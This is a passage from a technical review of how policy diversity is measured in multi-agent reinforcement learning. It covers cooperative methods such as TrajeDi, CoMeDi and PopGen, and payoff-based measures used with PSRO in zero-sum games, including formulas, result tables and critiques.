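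Estimating probabilities from sampled actions also adds noise. With 100 samples each, the two identical coin-tossers would appear about 0.06 apart on average. McKee and colleagues sensibly advise against using EAV to test whether a population has any diversity.

They trained populations of different sizes on four games. They then grouped agents from different populations and measured how well they did on a level that all of them had trained on. Each cell below gives the EAV, followed by the average individual reward or, for Capture the Flag, the Elo rating:

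| Game | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch (the orchard) | 0; 192 | 0.20; 191 | 0.36; 187 | 0.49; 184 | not tested |
| Traffic Navigation | 0; 56.8 | 0.08; 55.7 | 0.13; 57.5 | 0.18; 58.8 | not tested |
| Overcooked (the kitchen) | 0; 200 | 0.15; 264 | 0.36; 281 | 0.54; 303 | not tested |
| Capture the Flag | 0; 751 | 0.19; 936 | 0.34; 1042 | 0.44; 1123 | 0.48; 1145 |

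EAV rose with population size in every game. The first increase, from a population of one, follows from the definition, because a single agent has no other agent to differ from. The later increases are empirical findings, because an average over pairs doesn't have to rise as agents are added.

Performance improved only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. The largest and smallest Capture the Flag populations differed by 394 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 91% for the stronger one. The small changes in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation were well within the variation between runs.

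EAV didn't predict which games would benefit. With eight agents, it was higher in HarvestPatch than in Capture the Flag, but only Capture the Flag showed a gain. In Overcooked, EAV more than tripled between two agents and eight, but the accompanying 15% rise in reward was too small to distinguish from chance, even with 20 runs. The clear improvements were relative to agents trained alone. The experiment varied the number of partners, not the distance between them, so it can't show whether distance itself helped.

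McKee and colleagues showed that EAV can detect a known source of variety. In HarvestPatch, they gave four agents different preferences about how to share rewards within the group. EAV was 0.37 for these agents, compared with 0.30 for agents with identical preferences or none.

### Training partners to differ

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) introduced *fictitious co-play*, which produces varied partners without measuring the distance between their policies. The method first trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points, and keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each. It then trains a new agent to earn the highest reward with these partners, which are frozen so that the new agent has to adapt to them. However, nothing prevents several of the partners from settling on the same strategy.

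*Trajectory diversity*, or TrajeDi, adds a reward for difference. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train *n* partners together with a common best response, BR, to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big[J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big]+J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR})+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

The partners must do well with copies of themselves, BR must do well with everyone, and α sets the value of diversity. The last term extends the Jensen-Shannon divergence to whole trajectories τ:

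$$\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t\ln\frac{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}\Big],\qquad \delta_{i,t}(\tau)=\prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}$$

Here δ measures how likely policy *i* is to take the actions around step *t*, and $\bar\delta$ is the average of δ over the population. If γ is 0, only the action at step *t* counts. If γ is 1, every action in the episode counts equally and the result is the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence between trajectories.

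Lupu and colleagues introduced γ because policies can produce trajectories that differ only trivially. Suppose two partners act identically for 100 steps, except that one begins with a harmless hop to the left and the other with a hop to the right. They never produce the same trajectory, so with γ = 1 their diversity is ln 2, about 0.69, the maximum for two policies. With γ = 0 it is about 0.007. But the robots that choose opposite exits get the same two scores, because γ changes how much a single step counts regardless of whether that step matters.

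Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi on a game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table and the other picks a column. Eight row-and-column combinations pay 1 but are incompatible with one another. The first column also pays 1 with either of the first two rows. They trained 50 populations of two partners each, and the best responses from separate populations always cooperated perfectly with each other. Without the diversity term, the best responses did only slightly better than chance.

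The game's structure explains this success. No single response works well with partners that use different incompatible combinations, but one can work well with both a partner that chooses the first row and a partner that chooses the second, because both rows give a reward with the first column. TrajeDi therefore leads every population to the first column by rewarding a difference that has no effect on cooperation.

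TrajeDi also helped in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In their *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (2021), Lupu, Cui and colleagues compare best responses to pools of agents trained with Other-Play, a method that avoids some arbitrary conventions. Adding TrajeDi raised the average cross-play score from 23.66 to 24.09 while self-play stayed near 24.2, closing about three quarters of the gap between the two scores. However, the unfamiliar partners came from other runs of the same method, which makes them easier to work with than a person or an agent trained in another way.

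#### Maximum entropy training

Zhao and colleagues began with a measure that rewards agents both for acting unpredictably and for differing from one another:

$$\mathrm{PD}=\frac1n\sum_i H(\pi_i)+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_j)$$

where *H* is entropy. The second term requires comparing every pair and has no upper limit. They therefore replaced the whole measure with the entropy of the population's average policy, $\bar\pi$:

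$$\mathrm{PE}=H(\bar\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i H(\pi_i)+\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

PE is never larger than PD, because the Jensen-Shannon term can't exceed the average KL divergence between pairs. During training, an agent that takes action *a* receives a bonus of $-\alpha\ln\bar\pi(a\mid s)$. If α is 1, the bonus is 4.6 for an action that the population takes 1% of the time and 0.69 for one that it takes half the time.

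Agents can earn this bonus without becoming different from one another. Two identical players who each toss a coin between the levers have a PE of ln 2, the same as a pair in which one player always pulls lever 1 and the other always pulls lever 2. A newcomer can learn two conventions only from the pair that differs, because the identical players are both unpredictable.

In one Overcooked kitchen, Zhao and colleagues' population entropy was 0.99 without a bonus and 1.79 with the largest bonus they tried. Choosing evenly among the game's six actions also gives an entropy of 1.79 (ln 6). The bonus clearly raised entropy, but this number doesn't show whether the partners had different strategies or were mostly acting at random. In the video of a high-entropy population, one cook throws an onion into a random spot.

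After training this population, the method freezes it and trains a new agent with its members, choosing difficult partners more often. With four partners and the simplest setting, the easiest partner is chosen 10% of the time and the hardest 40%. This discourages the new agent from earning a high average score while neglecting a difficult partner.

### Differences that a newcomer can ignore

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that training partners to have different action distributions can reward irrelevant variation. In their example, two Overcooked teams divide the work identically but walk around the kitchen by different routes. The action distance between the teams is large, but swapping cooks between them wouldn't lower the score.

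Their game Blind Bandits shows how this affects a pool. Two players each make a series of left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many conventions lead to one outcome and are compatible with one another, while exactly one leads to a different outcome and is incompatible with the rest. A useful pool needs both kinds. An earlier method that rewards KL divergence usually found only the compatible conventions, because there are many different ones.

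*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) reports a similar problem in a game where only certain locations provide a reward. A standard method produced teammates whose policies differed superficially but didn't cover all the locations. An agent trained with them would be unprepared for a teammate heading to one of the missing locations.

Comparing states instead of actions only partly helps. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) rewards partners for reaching states from which an observer could tell which partner is acting. This ignores actions with no visible effect, but two cooks who take different routes to the same pot would still count as different.

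### Measuring difference by failed cooperation

Sarkar and colleagues instead consider two conventions different if players who follow them do badly together. They judge a pool *D* by taking each partner that a newcomer might meet, finding the pool member that does best with that partner, and averaging the resulting returns. Adding a convention π improves this average by at least

$$p(\pi)\Big[J(\pi,\pi)-\max_{\pi'\in D}J(\pi,\pi')\Big]$$

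where *p*(π) is the probability of meeting a partner who uses π. Suppose the pool contains only "always lever 1". If both players must pull the same lever, adding "always lever 2" improves the average by the probability of meeting someone who pulls lever 2. If any lever pays, it adds nothing.

Their method, *CoMeDi*, trains conventions one after another. Each new convention tries to maximise

$$J(\pi,\pi)-\alpha\,J(\pi,\pi^*)+\beta\,J_M(\pi,\pi^*)$$

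Here π* is the earlier convention with which the new one does best. The first two terms reward high self-play and low cross-play, and the third guards against a problem explained below. In Blind Bandits tests with ten different starting points, the second convention consistently reached the outcome that the first did not.

The objective leaves out *p*(π) because the people or agents the newcomer will meet are usually unknown. As a result, a convention that nobody would use counts as much as a common one.

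#### How agents can fake incompatibility

Partners can also get low cross-play scores by sabotaging the game. In an Overcooked example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start. A partner from the same training run recognises the signal and picks up the plate, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook stops cooperating. Self-play scores are therefore high and cross-play scores low, even if both cooks would otherwise have used the same strategy. Sarkar and colleagues call this a *handshake*.

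According to Sarkar and colleagues, LIPO, an earlier method by Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, also minimises cross-play but doesn't fundamentally solve this problem. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) warns that self-sabotaging teammates can make it harder to train a cooperative agent.

CoMeDi addresses this with *mixed-play*. An episode begins with a random mixture of actions from self-play and cross-play, then switches without warning to self-play. The term $J_M$ rewards only what happens after the switch. A cook that sees an untouched plate can no longer conclude that it will be rewarded for failing, because it may be rewarded for succeeding in the rest of the episode.

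Another method, ADVERSITY, handles the problem in Hanabi by using the players' hidden cards. It reinterprets what a player has seen as part of a plausible self-play game, so the player can't tell which kind of partner it has. This doesn't work in games without hidden information, such as the version of Overcooked that Sarkar and colleagues used.

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in a game where two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, and the maximum score is 2. The first convention suited a hand-written partner that preferred the right, so a good second convention would suit one that preferred the left.

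| Weight on mixed-play, β | Self-play | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games where a player stepped off | Score with left-preferring partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The convention with the lowest cross-play score was the least useful with the new partner. A weight of 0.5 gave the best result, while a weight of 1 made the second convention too similar to the first. Cross-play is therefore a better guide than action distance only if the partners are trying to cooperate.

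#### A test with people

In a study with 25 people, Sarkar and colleagues compared four agents in an Overcooked kitchen where players easily block each other. The agent trained with CoMeDi averaged 3.68, while an expert human partner averaged 3.25. The agent trained by minimising cross-play without mixed-play averaged 2.48, the one trained with KL-based diversity 2.24, and the self-play agent 2.08.

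Replacing KL divergence with cross-play improved the score by only 0.24, while adding mixed-play improved it by another 1.20. Preventing sabotage seems to have mattered much more than the choice of diversity measure. But the study tested a single trained agent of each kind, so the differences may not hold for new training runs.

Most participants used little of the variety in the eight conventions that CoMeDi generated. A classifier judged which convention best matched each situation during play. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Three of the eight were never the best match in the situations that clearly fitted one convention. Nobody followed a single convention all the time, so knowing several was probably still useful.

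### Partners that call for different replies

*Best-response diversity* compares partners by the policy that would do best with each. In the game where both players must pull the same lever, "always lever 1" and "always lever 2" need different responses, but two cooks who take different routes to the same pot can often work with the same teammate. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, agents trained with pools of teammates that had this diversity earned higher average returns with unseen teammates in two games.

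*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* estimates the set of replies an agent needs to cover every possible teammate. If players score only by choosing the same lever out of ten, a newcomer needs ten replies, however many partners are in the pool, but one reply is enough if any lever scores. The paper criticises earlier diversity measures as heuristics with no clear connection to robustness.

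Best responses also have a practical weakness, because a partner may have many equally good ones. If every lever gives the same reward, training might settle on lever 3 for one partner and lever 7 for another. The distance between these replies would suggest a difference that doesn't affect the reward. Testing each reply with the other partner would show that both work equally well.

*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, uses best-response diversity to analyse training pools. It finds that larger pools can improve performance if their diversity also increases. Fictitious co-play and COLE, neither of which has an explicit diversity mechanism, gained nothing when their pools grew from 24 to 36 agents. This supports the idea that extra partners help only if the agent learns something new from them, but it doesn't show that a higher diversity score always leads to a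 higher return.

### Comparing descriptions of strategies

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, measure differences between written descriptions of strategies. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the game and proposes many ways to play it, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot. It then selects the best proposals.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector *e* of length 1. The distance between two descriptions is $\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k^\top e_\ell)}$, and the diversity score is the average over all pairs.

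3. A language model writes a program to carry out each strategy. Another model watches recordings of the program and judges whether it follows the description, and an adviser model suggests improvements.
4. A new agent trains with the finished programs, meeting those it finds difficult more often.

The score applies SND to descriptions instead of policies. Two routes to the same pot would get similar descriptions, so the score leaves out much of the trivial variation. But it can also reward absurd strategies, since their descriptions may be very unusual. Generating many candidates and then selecting for quality is meant to prevent this.

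Teiletche and colleagues compared PopGen with self-play populations, fictitious co-play, maximum entropy training and CoMeDi. They tested each trained agent with four hand-written partners per game that no method had used in training. PopGen had the highest average reward in all four games. The table below gives the reward with each agent's worst partner, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs:

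| Game | PopGen | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 (CoMeDi) |
| Foraging | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 (fictitious co-play) |
| Predator and prey | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 (fictitious co-play) |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 (CoMeDi) |

Only the predator-and-prey result is a clear improvement. In Overcooked, PopGen's standard deviation is larger than its mean, so its runs must have been very uneven. Its higher average, 121 against CoMeDi's 86, also depends on one partner, which loads and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen averaged 341 with this partner, and CoMeDi 81. With the other three partners, PopGen averaged about 47 and CoMeDi about 88.

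The Overcooked baselines were also weak. When each of the 20 self-play policies played with a copy of itself, deliveries made up 0% of the recorded actions, after rounding. The policies had learned to earn rewards for intermediate steps such as filling pots, but had not learned to deliver the food. The bonus for maximum entropy training had a weight of 0.005, which had not generally increased entropy in Zhao and colleagues' own experiments. The two versions may not be directly comparable, but a larger bonus would have been worth trying.

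Teiletche and colleagues argue that self-play populations collapse to a few conventions. In the landmark game, four self-play policies covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks. Four policies that each chose a landmark independently at random would cover 2.7 on average, so this result shows the limits of relying on chance more than it shows a collapse. However, all four policies chose the same landmark in one of the five runs.

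#### When a program doesn't match its description

PopGen's diversity score doesn't measure what the programs do. The evaluator judged that the programs followed their descriptions in an average of 66% of recorded runs. Two programs with very different descriptions could therefore behave alike if one or both didn't carry out the intended strategy.

In an additional experiment, Teiletche and colleagues implemented the same descriptions in two ways, by writing programs and by writing reward functions from which neural networks learned. The diversity scores were identical because the descriptions were the same. However, the programs followed the descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the networks, and agents trained with the programs earned more in all four games. Measuring policy distances as well would help show whether differences in the descriptions had become differences in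 behaviour.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct strategies in Overcooked from one to eight, using copies to keep every pool at eight partners. Diversity rose from 0 with one strategy to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. The reward with the worst partner was near zero with one or two strategies and rose to up to 39 with three or more. Adding the fourth strategy increased the average reward by 34%.

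This is direct evidence that diversity and cooperation can rise together, but the number of strategies changed along with the diversity score. The score's levelling-off may also be partly arithmetic. If the average includes copies and all strategies are equally far apart, two strategies give 57% of the score for eight, and four give 86%. The levelling-off therefore doesn't establish that four strategies cover most of the game. A better test would keep the number of strategies at four and vary the distances between them.

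### Do higher diversity scores go with better results?

*On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examined this more directly in Overcooked. The researchers compared pools from fictitious co-play, maximum entropy training, TrajeDi and a method that gives agents random preferences. They also created pools by searching for teams that differed in how often they picked up onions and dishes or put ingredients in pots. They then used the same learning algorithm to train an agent on each pool, with three runs per pool, and tested the trained agents with *ZSC-Eval*'s partners.

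The most diverse pool produced worse coordination, and several diversity measures were poor indicators of success. One measure was the volume the partners covered in a space of event counts. Walking a different route to the same pot doesn't change these counts, so trivial differences in movement can't fully explain the failure. A highly varied pool may be harder to learn from, or it may contain partners unlike those in the test.

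Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, varied the goals of training partners instead of measuring their policies. They trained ten TrajeDi populations with different bonuses for intermediate steps, such as picking up a dish. At each step, the ten resulting best responses voted on what to do. Four ways of choosing the bonuses gave these results, with rewards averaged here over three kitchens:

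| How the bonuses were chosen | Average standard deviation of bonuses | Average reward with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.24 | 63 |
| By a language model | 3.06 | 75 |
| Evenly across the possible range | 2.95 | 87 |
| By a network that predicts performance | 2.29 | 87 |

The widest spread of bonuses gave the lowest reward, while the narrowest did about as well as any. This shows that the quality of training can outweigh its diversity. It isn't evidence that variety is harmful, because the predictive network selected bonuses that it predicted would work well. Voting also helped by itself. In one kitchen, ten TrajeDi agents with identical bonuses earned 67 together, compared with 21 for a single agent.

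Specialisation may matter too. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, find that an agent needs partners that are both specialised and diverse to become robust. They measure both properties using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. These measures could help distinguish a pool of committed specialists from one whose members differ but behave unpredictably.

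Some newer studies report policy distances alongside performance, but the methods they compare differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of distance. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) measures diversity as the smallest Jensen-Shannon divergence between any two partners in a pool. Averaged across all the study's Overcooked kitchens, this divergence ranges from 0.30 to 0.43 for four methods. The study's own method, which varies both partners and environments, produces a pool about as diverse as fictitious co-play does. Any difference in how well the two methods cooperate with unfamiliar partners could therefore come from the varied environments.

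A more decisive experiment would use the same method to create many pools of training partners, with the same number of partners and average skill but different policy distances. It would train several agents on each pool and test them with the same people and independently built agents. Comparing the trained agents' returns with action distance, cross-play and best-response diversity would show which measure predicts success, and whether any predicts it better than testing the trained agent with a few unfamiliar partners.

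## Do policy distances show whether a population can withstand new opponents?

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock and one that always plays paper have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible. An opponent can still beat a player who switches between them at random, because neither ever plays scissors. A policy that plays each move a third of the time does not lose on average to any opponent, but a population of its copies has a mean distance of 0.

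Withstanding opponents is a matter of *exploitability*, the amount that an ideal opponent could gain. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing all three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a pair of strategies σ is the average amount that each player could gain by switching to a best response:

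$$\epsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[\max_{\pi}U_i(\pi,\sigma_{-i})-U_i(\sigma)\Big]$$

Here $U_i$ is player *i*'s expected payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other player's strategy. If the result is 0, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*. Some papers add the two gains instead of averaging them, which doubles every value.

A player with several policies can mix them, so Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, define *population exploitability* as the exploitability of the population's least exploitable mixture. With only rock and paper, that mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. An opponent can then win an average of 1/3 of a point per round by playing either paper or scissors. Adding scissors lowers the population's exploitability to 0, but the mean policy distance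 stays at 1.

### Why training can go round in circles

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game *transitive* if every agent has a rating and results depend only on the difference between ratings. In a *cyclic* game, wins against some agents come with losses against others. The paper proves that every game of the kind it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

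Training each new agent to beat the latest one works well in transitive games. But in rock-paper-scissors, it replaces rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. Although every agent beats its predecessor, training returns to rock after three rounds.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by keeping the earlier agents:

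1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game in which players can choose only among these policies. The equilibrium gives each policy a weight.
3. Train a best response to an opponent that picks policies at random according to these weights.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat until no response gains anything.

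Starting from rock, PSRO adds paper and then scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium gives them equal weight, and training stops. Population exploitability, which is measured on the best available mixture, falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0. The exploitability of PSRO's equilibrium mixture stays at 1 until scissors is added, because paper gets all the weight when the only alternative is rock. The best available mixture is therefore a fairer test of a population than the equilibrium mixture.

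Yao and colleagues prove that PSRO reaches an equilibrium in any finite game if every best response is exact. In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and a large game may need very many of them. Researchers have therefore added a diversity bonus to the third step, hoping to cover the game with fewer policies.

### Acting differently and scoring differently

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *behavioural diversity*, which means acting differently, from *response diversity*, which means getting different results against the same opponents.

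Suppose one policy always plays rock with the left hand and another always plays rock with the right. If the game treats the hands as different actions, a behavioural measure such as total variation distance puts the policies at a distance of 1. But both score 0, −1 and 1 against rock, paper and scissors, so a measure based on payoffs can't separate them. Ignoring this difference is right if exploitation is the only concern. Behavioural measures can also understate a difference that decides the result, as with the two robots that acted alike until they chose opposite exits.

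Payoff-based methods are often designed to enlarge a population's *gamescape*, the set of all payoff lists that its mixtures can produce against a given set of opponents. The term "behavioural diversity" can be confusing, because *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a measure calculated from payoffs.

### Effective diversity

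Balduzzi and colleagues introduced a measure that counts only policies with positive weight in the equilibrium:

$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\max(\phi_{ij},0)$$

Here $p_i$ is policy *i*'s equilibrium weight and $\phi_{ij}$ is its payoff against policy *j*. In rock-paper-scissors every weight is 1/3 and three pairings are wins, so *effective diversity* is 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves it at 1/3, because the two copies together have the same weight as the original. If one policy beats all the others, it has all the weight and effective diversity is 0.

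To increase this measure, Balduzzi and colleagues train each positively weighted policy only against opponents it already beats or ties. They tested the method on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide ten coins among three areas, and on a related game about placing servers near customers. The method produced populations that beat those from ordinary PSRO and self-play for the same number of best-response calculations.

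A method that ignores defeats can miss a winning strategy. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, X, that beats each of the others by 0.4. The method finds rock, paper and scissors but never X. For example, rock trains against rock and scissors, and earns 0.5 on average against them, while X would earn only 0.4. Ordinary PSRO trains against all three moves equally, so it finds X, which earns 0.4 while each of the others averages 0.

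Adding X would make the population impossible to exploit, lowering its exploitability from 0.4 to 0. It would also lower effective diversity from 1/3 to 0, the lowest possible score, because X beats everything else.

### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues instead use a *determinantal point process*, a way of drawing random subsets that favours dissimilar members. It starts from the payoff table *M*, with a row for each policy and a column for each opponent, and calculates $L=MM^\top$. Each entry of *L* compares two policies by multiplying their payoffs against each opponent and adding up the products. The probability of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of its part of *L*. *Expected cardinality* is the average size of the subset:

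$$\mathrm{EC}=\operatorname{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of *L*. For rock-paper-scissors,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The empty subset has determinant 1, each of the three single moves has 2, each of the three pairs has 3, and the full set has 0. These add up to 1 + 6 + 9 + 0 = 16, so the average size is (6 × 1 + 9 × 2)/16 = 1.5. The eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0 give the same average. The process never draws all three moves together because the payoffs of any two determine those of the third.

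Perez Nieves and colleagues added this measure to PSRO as a bonus and tested it on payoff tables from 28 real-world games. In the table of results between 888 StarCraft policies, the new method had the lowest exploitability, with a population of fewer than 50 policies. Its exploitability came close to zero in almost all 28 games.

Expected cardinality can also reward useless policies. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a further move, "forfeit", that loses to the other three. Adding it to the population doubles expected cardinality from 1.5 to 3. A move that beat the other three by 1 would have exactly the same effect, because reversing all of a policy's results leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The table compares several populations in the game with forfeits:

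| Population | Mean total variation distance | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, two copies of scissors | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, forfeit | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 0 |
| Three copies of the equal mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three diversity measures reliably tracks exploitability. In training, the bonus is weighed against the payoff, so a method would add "forfeit" only if the bonus had a large weight. Expected cardinality also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff raises it from 1.5 to 1.85 for rock, paper and scissors, although the game is essentially the same.

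### Attempts to combine and unify the measures

Liu and colleagues (2021) reward a new policy for its payoff, for behaving differently, and for getting different results. The behavioural bonus is the divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the current mixture, each played against the opponent's mixture. Because this is hard to calculate exactly, they train a neural network on situations and actions that are common under the existing policies. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones, so they use its error as the bonus.

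The response bonus is the squared distance from the new policy's list of payoffs to the gamescape. If a population has rock and paper and the opponents are rock, paper and scissors, the bonus is 4.5 for scissors and 0 for any mixture of rock and paper. But it is 3.5 for a policy that always forfeits, whose payoffs are new only because they are so bad.

Liu and colleagues tested these bonuses in a game where players choose points on a plane with seven humps. A good player has to stay near the humps but cover all seven. Final exploitability, multiplied by 100, was:

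| Training method | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PSRO | 54.7 |
| Parallel PSRO, no bonus | 13.2 |
| Parallel PSRO, response bonus | 13.8 |
| Parallel PSRO, behavioural bonus | 41.1 |
| Parallel PSRO, both bonuses | 13.3 |

The large improvement came from training several responses at once, as Parallel PSRO does, and neither bonus improved on it. The behavioural bonus alone made the result worse by this measure. However, a separate test of each population's best mixture gave almost the same result with this bonus as with none, so the main problem was probably the mixture that PSRO chose.

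In simulated eleven-a-side football, the method with both bonuses had the largest goal difference against built-in opponents and won about 60% of its matches against the other methods. Exploitability was too hard to calculate in football, so these results don't show how the team would fare against an opponent trained to beat it.

A different group, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put several measures into one formula:

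$$\mathrm{UDM}=\sum_i f(\lambda_i)$$

The λ are again eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between policies, which can be computed from their payoffs or their action probabilities. The function *f* sets how much each eigenvalue contributes. With $f(x)=x/(1+x)$ and similarities computed from payoffs as above, the formula gives expected cardinality. With $f(x)=\ln x$, it gives the logarithm of the matrix's determinant.

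The paper also claims to cover effective diversity, but its proposed equivalent adds up the squares of weighted payoffs, while effective diversity adds up their sizes. Going from rock-paper-scissors to a balanced game with five moves, each of which beats two others, raises effective diversity from 0.33 to 0.40 but lowers the sum of squares from 0.074 to 0.032.

*Supplementary Material for A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that, with rescaled payoffs, adding a second copy of scissors to a population raises its diversity from 1.2 to 1.325. It presents this as an advantage over the determinant, which is zero in both cases. But a measure that rises when a population gains an exact duplicate is not ideal either.

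In the seven-hump game, exploitability (again multiplied by 100) was 2.07 for the 2022 method, 2.34 for parallel PSRO without a bonus, and 1.95 for a determinant-based bonus. These differences are smaller than the reported variation between runs. The 2022 method's populations had the best worst-case payoffs, but usually by a small margin.

### Can more diversity leave a population just as exploitable?

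Yao and colleagues object that a larger gamescape doesn't necessarily bring a population closer to equilibrium. Their proof uses a game in which one player has rock, paper, scissors and an improved version of each, while the opponent has only the basic moves. An improved move gets the same results as the basic one, except that it beats the opponent's move of the same type instead of drawing.

Suppose the player's population contains basic scissors, improved rock and improved paper. The tested opponents are rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two. The player can add either improved scissors or an equal mixture of basic and improved rock:

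| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against the mixture | Against scissors (not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scissors (already present) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half basic rock, half improved rock | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

Improved scissors has the same results as basic scissors against every tested opponent, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. The rock mixture enlarges the gamescape because the existing policies can't produce its negative result against the third opponent.

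The original population can guarantee a payoff of at most 1/5 against any opponent. Adding the rock mixture doesn't change this, because improved rock alone does at least as well against every opponent. Adding improved scissors raises the guaranteed payoff to 1/3. A larger gamescape is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for lower exploitability.

### Measuring distance from the nearest mixture

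Yao and colleagues' alternative is to enlarge the *policy hull*, the set of all mixtures of the population's policies. Their method, PSD-PSRO, trains a new policy to maximise

$$u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where *u* is the payoff against the opponent's mixture σ, $\mathcal H$ is the policy hull and λ sets the value of diversity. The states *s* come from games between the new policy and the opponent's mixture. In practice, the method samples some mixtures from the hull and uses the nearest.

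Distance from the hull is also a policy distance, but it is measured to the nearest mixture of the population's policies instead of averaged over the population. If the population contains rock and paper, an equal mixture of them is 0.5 from each in total variation. Its distance from the hull is 0, which is correct because the mixture gives the player no new option.

If one population's hull contains another's, the containing population can't be more exploitable, but it can be equally exploitable, though Yao and colleagues sometimes write as though it must be less so. For example, adding "forfeit" to rock and paper enlarges the hull but leaves exploitability at 1/3, while adding scissors lowers it to 0. Forfeit and scissors are equally far from every mixture of rock and paper, so the choice between them has to be based on the payoff term, not on distance from the hull.

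The experimental results still support the method. In Leduc, a small poker game, it reached lower exploitability than three other versions of PSRO. In eight-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, its final agents won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63% against parallel PSRO and 64% against the method based on effective diversity. The results come from five runs.

### Using exploitability to choose new policies

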